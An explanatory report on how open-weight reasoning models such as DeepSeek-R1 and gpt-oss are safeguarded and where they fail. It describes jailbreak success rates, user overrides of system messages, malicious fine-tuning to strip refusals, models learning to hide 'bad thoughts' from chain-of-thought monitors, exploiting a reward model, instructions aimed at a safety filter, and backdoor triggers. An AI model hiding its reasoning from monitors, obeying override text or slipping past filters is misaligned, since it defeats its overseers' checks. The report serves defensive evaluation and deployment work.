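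On HarmBench, a public benchmark that measures resistance to harmful requests, the unfiltered R1 scored 35.0% when the judge saw its chain of thought and 58.0% when DeepSeek hid it. In many cases, then, the reasoning contained unsafe material that the final answer left out. With the filter, the scores rose to 89.3% and 96.3%. Not all of these failures are dangerous, since R1 did especially badly on copyright questions, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". But a person who runs the downloaded model sees the reasoning as well as the answer, so the 35.0% score describes their situation better than the 58.0% score.

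### What the rejection rates show

In the paper's results table, R1 with its filter rejected 87.3% of attacks and o1 rejected 79.8%. The paper's text says that both rejected far more attacks than the other models, but it reverses their rates, giving R1 and o1 "79.8% and 87.3% respectively".

With its safety filter, DeepSeek-R1 rejected 87.3% of the attacks. Without the filter, it rejected only 1.9% of them, a smaller share than the 5.6% of ordinary questions it rejected. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from the keyword search and V3's review, which are not in R1's weights.

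Guo and colleagues write that both reasoning models rely more heavily on external controls than the others do, but they could measure this only for R1 because DeepSeek had no access to o1 without OpenAI's safeguards. The 79.8% refusal rate for o1 could come mostly from a filter, mostly from the model's training, or from both.

A service can reject most attacks and still give few useful answers. Behind its filter, R1 gave safe and useful answers to 8.4% of the jailbreak questions, and o1 to 8.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 51.9%, but it also gave more unsafe answers than either of them. V3, behind the same filter as R1, gave safe and useful answers to 51.2% and unsafe answers to only 2.3%. V3 resisted more of the attacks by itself, so the filter had less to block and more users received a proper answer. This suggests that safety training is worth having even in a service with a strong filter.

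### Why the model needs the filter

DeepSeek trained R1 for safety. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a scoring model on them, and used the scores in the last stage of R1's training. It used scores of this kind only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them can teach a model to exploit the scoring model instead of improving its answers.

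*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of how the model reasons, attributes R1's weaknesses to a lack of extensive safety training. It also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own figures, in which V3 without the filter gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time under attack. Since the two models have the same base, something in R1's later training probably made it easier to manipulate, though the comparison does not show what. Attackers can also use R1's reasoning to write jailbreaks. In the same study, jailbreaks written by R1 worked on R1 itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta.

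Other tests from early 2025 gave similar results. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 succeeded. The sample is small, but the result is close to the 85.9% that DeepSeek later published. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. However, an OpenAI safeguard rejected 44.8% of the inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini, so some of the difference may come from the safeguard around the model.

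Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They also warn that fine-tuning can weaken the protections in a public model.

Further training can strengthen them too. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), researchers retrained R1-series models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the original listed methods when asked about ways of executing a person, and the retrained version declined. That question has innocent uses in history or law, so refusing it is not clearly better by DeepSeek's own standard, which prefers a careful answer to a flat refusal. Still, open weights let other people improve a model's safety without waiting for its developer, though only those who choose the safer version benefit.

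### DeepSeek's advice and how much of it others can follow

After describing the filter, Guo and colleagues recommend that developers who offer services built on R1 "implement a similar risk control system", and they suggest adapting the rules to each service. After reporting the jailbreak results, they extend the advice to open-weight models in general, because copies that people run locally lack external controls.

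The advice is sound, and DeepSeek's own results support it unusually well. But it reached deployers about eight months after the weights did, and the MIT licence doesn't require anyone to follow it. It is also meant for developers who run services for other people, not for someone using R1 alone on a private machine. DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 covers a separate question, when to publish weights.

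A developer could rebuild much of the filter from the paper.

| Part of the filter | What the paper provides | What the deployer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A description of its purpose | The list itself, in every language the service supports |
| Review by a model | The full instructions, all eleven rules and the name of the reviewing model | Hardware for V3, or a smaller reviewer |
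| Decision to retract | The form of V3's verdict | The rule for which breaches lead to a refusal |
| What the user sees | A standard refusal | The wording, and a choice between holding answers back and withdrawing them |

The review stage is easier to reproduce than the keyword stage because DeepSeek has published both V3's weights and the review instructions. A deployer without a good keyword list could send every exchange to the reviewer. This would take more compute but would also catch harmful requests that contain no suspicious words.

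DeepSeek published smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, that it trained on R1's answers. A small deployer that chooses one of these because it cannot afford to run the full R1 will have the same problem with V3 as the reviewer, since V3 is just as large. It could give the same instructions to a smaller reviewer, but that reviewer might make more mistakes. The smaller R1 models also did not go through the reinforcement learning stage in which DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe answers, so the full model's scores may not apply to them.

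Anyone who copies the rules should read them closely first, because some are specific to DeepSeek's circumstances. These forbid explaining how to bypass network restrictions, glorifying "counter-mainstream culture", and predicting an earthquake or a stock market crash in the next six months. A European newspaper or university would probably want to change them. Every change to the rules, the reviewer or the keyword list makes DeepSeek's figures of 8.5% and 4.3% less relevant, so deployers need to test their own version, preferably on harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

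### The same weights on other companies' clouds

Many businesses rent access to R1 from a cloud company instead of using DeepSeek's service or buying their own hardware. The cloud company runs a copy of the weights on its own computers, and DeepSeek's filter is not included.

Amazon was the first cloud company to offer R1 as a fully managed service, through its Bedrock platform, according to *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS "highly" recommends adding Bedrock Guardrails, a set of content filters it sells, so customers have to set them up. Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (2025) reproduces AWS's advice that customers can use encryption and access controls by default, whereas they "can implement" content safeguards to suit their own policies. AWS adds that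 it does not share users' inputs or the model's outputs with model providers, which protects customers' privacy but also prevents DeepSeek from monitoring how they use R1.

The example requests on AWS's documentation page for DeepSeek-R1 contain no guardrail. A developer who copies them will use R1 without Amazon's content filters.

Customers who deploy R1 through two other Amazon products, Bedrock Marketplace and SageMaker JumpStart, have to do more to apply guardrails. A January 2025 AWS article, preserved as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2025), recommends guardrails because R1 is "an emerging model". At the time, these deployments supported guardrails only through a separate API, and an answer on Amazon's help forum, *Bedrock Guardrails with DeepSeek*, describes the same limit. The customer's own software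 has to send the text to that API and act on the result.

By contrast, when Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud, it announced that content filtering would be on by default, "with opt-out options for flexibility" (Microsoft, 2025). It repeated those terms for R1-0528, an updated version of the model.

According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of its portal for AI developers, the filter checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, rates its severity, and blocks anything at the medium level or above. A customer can switch the filter off when first deploying a model, or later with a toggle on the deployment's settings page. Customers who connect through an API other than Microsoft's standard one for these models get no filtering unless they add it themselves.

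Customers who keep the filter can write their own filter policy and apply it to particular deployments. Microsoft's template for doing so lists DeepSeek among the model providers. Microsoft's documentation is less clear about whether jailbreak detection is on by default. Its *Content filtering overview* describes the jailbreak classifier as optional, while another page includes prompt attacks among the risks that the default settings address for OpenAI's models on Azure. A company using R1 should check this setting, because the model resists jailbreaks poorly by itself.

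According to the overview, if the filter is offline or too slow, the request still goes through without filtering, and the response contains an error message. The customer's software has to look for that message to know that the answer was not filtered.

| Where R1 runs | Content filter at the start | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | Keyword search and review by V3 | DeepSeek |
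| Amazon Bedrock | Optional; the customer adds it | The customer |
| Microsoft's catalogue, standard API | On, for four kinds of harm | The customer |
| Microsoft's catalogue, another API | Off, unless the customer adds it | The customer |
| A downloaded copy | None | Whoever runs the copy |

By the definition used so far, neither cloud enforces its content filter, because customers can leave out Amazon's and switch off Microsoft's. Microsoft's default probably protects more people than Amazon's recommendation, because many developers keep default settings.

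Even when a filter is on, it may also cover different harms from DeepSeek's. The email that impersonates a bank breaks DeepSeek's rule against online fraud, but it contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so it falls under none of Microsoft's four default categories. For fraud and much of cybercrime, Azure's default may therefore not satisfy DeepSeek's advice to add comparable controls, although a deployer might reasonably believe it does.

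Outside testing gives some support for this concern. AppSOC, which sells security tests for AI, tried R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters and published the results in *DeepSeek with & without Azure Guardrails*. The filters cut the failure rate on jailbreaks from 37.6% to 5%, but failure rates remained very high in some critical areas. Without the filters, the Azure version behaved much like the copies AppSOC had downloaded from DeepSeek, which have the same weights. PointGuard AI's *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek R1*, an account of the same vendor's testing, covers malware and prompt injection among other threats and concludes that R1 is unsuitable for business use. The vendor has a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, so the drop in jailbreak failures is more informative. DeepSeek's own experiment also showed an improvement with a filter, although the attacks and the filter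 were different.

### Tests of a later DeepSeek model

DeepSeek's newer models are better at refusing direct requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused every direct request, but jailbreaks that required little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were detailed as well as harmful.

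These figures are not directly comparable with R1's because FAR.AI used a different model, different attacks and a narrower set of more dangerous requests. Its researchers also worked through DeepSeek's official API. Guo and colleagues had described the risk control system as part of DeepSeek's official services, without specifying whether it covered the API. Either the API had no such filter in 2026, or the filter missed almost everything. In both cases, a developer who pays DeepSeek for access cannot count on the 4.3% unsafe rate from the 2025 paper.

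People who run downloaded copies of V4-Pro have to supply their own filter. They also need to include jailbreaks in their tests, because FAR.AI would have found no failures if it had tested only direct requests.

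## OpenAI's gpt-oss and its advice to developers

OpenAI released the weights of two text-only reasoning models on 5 August 2025 and published its advice to developers the same day, whereas DeepSeek's advice on filters came eight months after R1's weights. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to use, change and redistribute them, even commercially. OpenAI offers neither model in ChatGPT or through its API, so people use them without those services' filters and monitoring.

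OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a model card rather than a system card because other organisations build the systems around the models and decide how to keep them safe. OpenAI writes that "in some contexts" developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to match the system-level protections of its API and products. It does not specify the contexts or list the safeguards. Judging by OpenAI's hosted service, the safeguards would include checks on requests and answers, monitoring, and a way to close accounts. A small firm can install a filter in an afternoon but cannot easily match OpenAI's staff of investigators.

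### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI spread its recommendations across the card, a usage policy and several technical guides.

| Recommendation | What can go wrong without it | What the weights enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Use OpenAI's message format | The model works badly, especially when it uses tools | Nothing; the host's software has to format each message |
| Keep the developer's rules and the user's text in separate roles | A user's text may gain the authority of the developer's rules | A trained preference for the higher role, which sometimes fails |
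| Keep the raw chain of thought from end users | Users may see harmful text or confidential instructions | The model labels its reasoning, but other software has to hide it |
| Add safeguards around the model | Harmful answers that get past the refusals reach the user | Refusals only |
| Do not use the models to diagnose or treat disease | A patient may act on a confident mistake | Nothing; the models answer health questions |
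| Obey the law | The user may face legal action | Refusals of some illegal requests |

The message format, called harmony, gives every message one of five roles, which rank from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message contains basic settings, such as the date and how long the model should reason. The developer message contains the application's rules. If a clinic's developer message forbids advice on doses and a patient asks the model to ignore that rule, the model should still follow it.

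Common programs for running models, such as Ollama, apply the format automatically, but anyone who writes their own software has to reproduce it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without it. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, published six days after the release, tells hosting providers that badly formatted prompts can cause "cascading generation issues" and will at least worsen tool use.

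The format affects safety as well as quality. The ranking works only if the software labels each message correctly. If an application pastes a user's text into the developer message, the model will treat it as one of the developer's own rules. The ranking helps a hosting company restrain its customers and a developer restrain its users, but it doesn't restrain whoever runs the weights, because that person can write the system message, which ranks highest.

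### Who should see the chain of thought

OpenAI advises developers not to show gpt-oss's raw chain of thought to end users, because it can contain invented facts or language that breaches OpenAI's safety policies, and can repeat instructions that the developer meant to keep private. These problems can appear because OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought. It wanted developers to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them while still misbehaving.

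The card allows developers to show the reasoning after filtering, moderating or summarising it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends showing a summary, as in ChatGPT, where a separate model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. A developer who follows this advice has to run a second model or hide the reasoning.

gpt-oss is trained to begin its reasoning with a marker for a channel called "analysis" and its answer with a marker for one called "final". The reasoning is still ordinary text, as the blog essay *what is reasoning* points out, so another program, called a parser, has to separate it from the answer. If the parser fails or is missing, the user may see the reasoning too.

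OpenAI tells hosting companies to return the model's reasoning to developers rather than delete it, because the model may call a tool, such as a web search, partway through its chain of thought and needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Developers then pass the reasoning back along with the tool's result. Under the convention OpenAI recommends for one common type of API, responses include the raw reasoning unless the developer asks for its removal, so the person who writes the chat window has to leave it out of the display.

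Hosts also handle reasoning differently, because the usual API standard did not cover it and each host made its own choice, according to *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a Mozilla.ai post about running gpt-oss with several hosts. A developer who switches hosts should check again what users can see. Hiding the reasoning made R1's output considerably safer in DeepSeek's test, and OpenAI's warning suggests that gpt-oss has a similar problem.

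### The usage policy and medical use

OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss is two sentences long and requires only that developers comply with applicable law. A developer who shows users the raw chain of thought or runs no filter does not breach it, unless a law requires otherwise.

The medical limit is also absent from that policy. It appears in the model card, where OpenAI writes that the models do not replace a medical professional and are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. By contrast, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the general rules for its products and services, prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review. OpenAI can suspend customers who break such a rule on its own service. For gpt-oss, it has a form for reporting content that violates its policies, but it does not receive data sent to self-hosted models and cannot revoke users' access to them.

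The card gives deployers reasons for using the models in health care and reasons for caution. On HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, close to the 59.8% of OpenAI's hosted o3 model and far above GPT-4o's 32.0%. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter. For example, a clinic could keep patients' messages on its own computers.

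The gpt-oss models make many factual mistakes when they cannot look things up. On SimpleQA, a set of short but hard general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78.2% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 91.4%, compared with 75.0% for the hosted o4-mini. These rates do not carry over to medical questions, but they show that the models often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI notes that web access tends to reduce such errors.

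### Scores for refusals and instructions

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with hosted models on two sets of requests for forbidden content. The older set had become too easy; both gpt-oss models avoided unsafe answers at least 94% of the time in every category. The newer set uses longer, less straightforward conversations that better represent real use. An answer passes unless it is unsafe, so refusals and careful replies both count. AI models graded the answers.

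| Test (2025 results, higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit requests | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Violent illicit requests | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% | Not given |
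| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% | Not given |
| Following the system message when a user tries to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% | Not given |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer forbade | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% | Not given |
| Withholding a password in the developer message | 100.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% | Not given |

The first four rows come from the newer set, which has eleven categories. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did better than o4-mini in nine of them and tied with it in one. By this measure, people who download it get refusals about as good as those of a hosted OpenAI model from the same period. The card does not say whether the hosted models' scores include any external filters.

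Nearly a third of the answers to non-violent illicit requests were still unsafe, and the earlier request for a fake bank email falls roughly into this category. The jailbreak scores look much better, but OpenAI built that test by inserting known jailbreaks into examples from the older, easier set. The scores are therefore little evidence of how the models would handle a new jailbreak or a long, realistic conversation.

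The clearest weakness of the gpt-oss models is in following the order of priority among roles. Users who tried to override the system message succeeded 22.0% of the time with gpt-oss-120b and 36.1% with gpt-oss-20b, but only 8.3% with o4-mini. OpenAI does not know why. It concludes that developers may be less able to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss with system-message rules than OpenAI is with o4-mini. This affects developers who try to follow OpenAI's advice, because a system message is the easiest safeguard to add. They would do better to keep secrets out of the system message and to check answers with separate software. OpenAI also points out that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, because they can change its weights.

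### The worst-case test

Those scores describe the model as OpenAI released it. Attackers can modify it, so OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. The method assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacks the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

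In the first part of the test, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants. Refusal rates for unsafe prompts fell to almost zero, and the model's general ability stayed intact. In the second part, OpenAI trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, with tools for running commands. It released neither version.

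OpenAI wanted to know whether these versions reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. High is below Critical, the level GPT-6 Astra later reached in cybersecurity. In biology, a model is at High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so it used o3 as a reference point. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate what an attacker might get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

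OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether it would add much to what people could already download. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past the other models' refusals on the long biology questions, but did not fine-tune those models.

#### Biology

The released gpt-oss scored about zero on long written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert score of about 20%. The initial score reflected refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, so a test of refusals alone is a poor basis for deciding to release weights.

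The fine-tuned model did less well on practical laboratory work. In one test, it had to find the cause of failed experiments in 52 procedures that scientists had written from their own work and that could not be found online. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of expert scores, and no model reached it. On a similar test with published procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

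The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. The fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 on those, and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High.

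The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable than the other open models, mostly by small margins. It was clearly better only on the test with unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss without the extra training also beat the other open models. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models can do.

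That conclusion depended partly on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and its follow-up tests showed that they had largely closed the gap. If OpenAI had released the same weights before those two models appeared, gpt-oss would have been a larger advance over existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases could each add very little risk but together reach a high level, so they say developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

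The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the others and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the risk. Testing the models unevenly in this way strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, but it also means that the researchers did not establish the worst case for the open models already in circulation.

#### Cybersecurity

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser helped with only 4% of the tasks. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. No model carried out an attack from start to finish without help in any of five simulated computer networks.

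An attacker can also try the same task many times. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Repeated attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so Wallace and colleagues replaced *k* with *k*^*α* and fitted *α* to the results. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures would risk exposing someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program.

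Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. These weaknesses made it safer in 2025, but later models may not be as safe, because developers are trying to fix them for ordinary customers.

#### Data filtering

OpenAI had also filtered harmful material out of the training data, especially on hazardous biology, and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. To measure the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini that had trained on the full amount and had its refusals removed. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Halving some datasets apparently did not remove enough of the relevant knowledge for data filtering to protect the open weights.

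### Outside review and what the test missed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio; METR, which evaluates AI models; and Daniel Kang, who researches AI agents that exploit software flaws. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The changes improved the experiment as well as the write-up, and included more training data on laboratory procedures and the new test with unpublished procedures.

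OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from reviewers. They wanted the model to choose the best of several attempts in every test, but OpenAI did this only in some tests because it expected little gain. OpenAI also kept a test of published laboratory procedures that the reviewers considered too unrealistic to use for setting a threshold. Finally, it declined to calculate what an attacker could achieve by combining a hosted model with an open one that answers whatever the hosted model refuses. OpenAI argued that this would reveal little because hosted models already answer most of the harmless questions in these tests. That may be true of the tests, but Anthropic has since described a platform that sent a competitor's model the biology requests that Claude would refuse.

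Wallace and colleagues list further limits. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were basic, and most tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Some results varied by several points by chance. They also did not test whether further pretraining, on material such as the documents OpenAI had filtered out, would make the model more dangerous. An attacker with a better method could therefore exceed OpenAI's "worst case".

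### Why OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI could control everyone's access to gpt-oss only until it released the weights. If it had found before release that the fine-tuned version reached High, it could have kept the weights private. If it had found this a week after release, it could have done little more than warn people.

The lack of later remedies is also why gpt-oss was compared with other open models. Wallace and colleagues write that they therefore gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much harm the model would add to what existing technology already allows. A later section covers RAND's review of 37 model families, which examines how common this kind of testing is.

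The test will be useful only for a limited time. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer would then need either weights that resist harmful fine-tuning or a society better prepared for biological and cyber attacks. Their paper does not provide a way to achieve either.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released a tool that deployers can use to build the missing filter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company fine-tuned both gpt-oss models to classify text under a policy that the deployer writes. The deployer gives the classifier this policy along with a user's message, a model's answer or a whole conversation. The classifier reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict. The deployer's software then blocks the text, sends it to a person or does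 nothing.

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of human-labelled examples rather than from the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer edits the text of the policy, and the next check uses the new version. A gaming forum could write rules about cheating, and a bank could write rules about emails that impersonate it. OpenAI wrote the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* with ROOST, which develops open-source tools for online safety. The guide's sample spam policy puts phishing in its most serious class.

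In the guide, ROOST and OpenAI also recommend writing policies with clear definitions, explicit criteria and examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden content. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens but may misapply long ones, and checking content against several policies at once slightly reduces accuracy.

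#### Accuracy and delay

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives results for a test in which each model applied several policies at once.

| Model | Texts classified correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
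| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The 46.3% score understates how often the model judges a single policy correctly, because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right 0.86^5, or about 47%, of the time. Five is a hypothetical number, and a deployer cannot work out from the table how often the filter would be wrong under a single policy. The table shows that the extra training helped, and that OpenAI's internal tool, which uses the same approach, still scored higher on this test.

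In the launch announcement, OpenAI says the models can take a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. It doesn't give the delay in seconds. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning of this kind used as much as 16% of all computing power. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the models.

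To save time, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers designed to miss very little, and sends only the text they select to its slower reasoning tool. This has the same weakness as DeepSeek's two-stage filter, because text the first stage misses never reaches the second. OpenAI also sometimes shows the user an answer while the check is still running. This keeps the service fast, but the user may read a harmful answer before the system can act.

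#### Why it should not be the chatbot

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends using the gpt-oss-safeguard models to classify content, not to chat with end users, because the original gpt-oss models are better for chat. Since anyone can ignore this advice, OpenAI also tested the new models' safety in chat. It did not repeat the earlier worst-case test because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training the new models, and so judged that the earlier results still applied.

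Deployers should also test whether users can manipulate the filter. The text it checks may contain instructions aimed at it, and the original gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's. The extra training may have reduced this weakness, but the accuracy table does not measure it.

### Later changes

OpenAI has since added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which developers can use with gpt-oss-safeguard or other reasoning models. The policies cover graphic violence, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. They save small developers the difficult work of defining each harm, though developers still have to run the classifier and act on its results.

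In August 2026, OpenAI still presented gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in its help article on open-weight models. In the June version, OpenAI directs people with questions to the Hugging Face community and people with software faults to the maintainers of the program they use. OpenAI does not help set up or debug self-hosted copies.

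## Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance for companies that run open weights

DeepSeek and OpenAI each wrote advice for users of their own models. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for companies that run any open-weight model on their own infrastructure. Scovetta (2026), who manages security assurance at Microsoft, announced it on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a white paper with a shared list of risks, evaluations and controls. The two companies keep the list of risks on GitHub, where anyone can propose changes.

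### The argument and the list of risks

"Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," Microsoft and NVIDIA write, as quoted by Help Net Security. They argue that risk also depends on what the model can do, what a company uses it for and which safeguards surround it. A model that summarises public reports for one analyst can do little damage when it goes wrong. The same model could do far more damage if it had access to customer records and a payment system, and so could a closed model with the same access.

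When a model's weights are open, the company running it has to supply the controls. Microsoft and NVIDIA write that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", though the company can still enforce its own.

This is a good argument for a company deciding how to deploy a model, but it is weaker as a claim about risk to the public, because anyone who wants to misuse a model with published weights can deploy it without safeguards.

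Microsoft and NVIDIA sort 30 types of risk into five categories. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives 15 types as examples. To illustrate these risks, suppose an online kitchen appliance retailer uses an open-weight reasoning model as a support agent. The agent answers 10,000 messages a month and has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. The retailer fine-tuned the model on its old support emails and compressed it to fit on one server.

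| Category | Examples of risk types | What could happen at the retailer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber, malicious tool calls, extraction of the safety policy | A message tricks the agent into refunding an order that the sender never placed |
| Data protection | Disclosure of personal data or training data, model theft | The agent gives one customer another customer's address |
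| Content | Self-harm, child safety, non-consensual sexual imagery, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Someone uses the support chat to ask how to make a bomb |
| Human-AI interaction | Deception, dark patterns (designs that steer people against their own interests), sycophancy | The agent agrees with an impatient customer that a faulty cooker is safe to use |
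| Bias | AI profiling, marginalisation | The agent offers smaller refunds to people who write poor English |

### Confirming where the file came from

Before a company downloads a model, others may have modified, repackaged or redistributed it, and may have removed the original developer's safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out what a file is and who published it before testing what it does.

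The main tool for this is a cryptographic signature. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how signing works for models, which usually consist of several large files. The developer computes a hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from its own copy and compares them with the list. The check fails if any file the recipient uses doesn't match.

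The retailer should run this check straight after the download and again just before it loads the model, in case someone changes the files in between. RAND, a research organisation, also lists isolated storage for weights as a defence against tampering. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise the company to record its integrity as an open risk. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to accept that risk, though recording it doesn't make the file any safer.

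A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since they were signed, not that the model is safe, fair or accurate. If one of the developer's employees tampered with the model before it was signed, the signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends that developers sign models as early as possible and also sign statements about how they made the model and what data went into it.

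When the retailer fine-tunes or compresses the model, it produces new files that the original signature does not cover. The retailer has to sign the new version and keep a record of the original model.

Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code as soon as a program loads the file. F5 Labs, a security research group that Help Net Security cites, warns that a model repository's scans do not guarantee that its files are safe. Companies can refuse Pickle files and accept a format such as Safetensors instead. Hugging Face has contributed Safetensors to an industry security project, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*.

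### Why behaviour tests cannot identify a file

Microsoft and NVIDIA write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The main reason is that a model may have a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the altered model can give the same answers as the original.

Testing is unlikely to find a trigger that the attacker can use with a single message, as a rough calculation shows. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possible phrases. A retailer that sends a million test messages, each with a different random phrase, has a one in a million chance of finding it.

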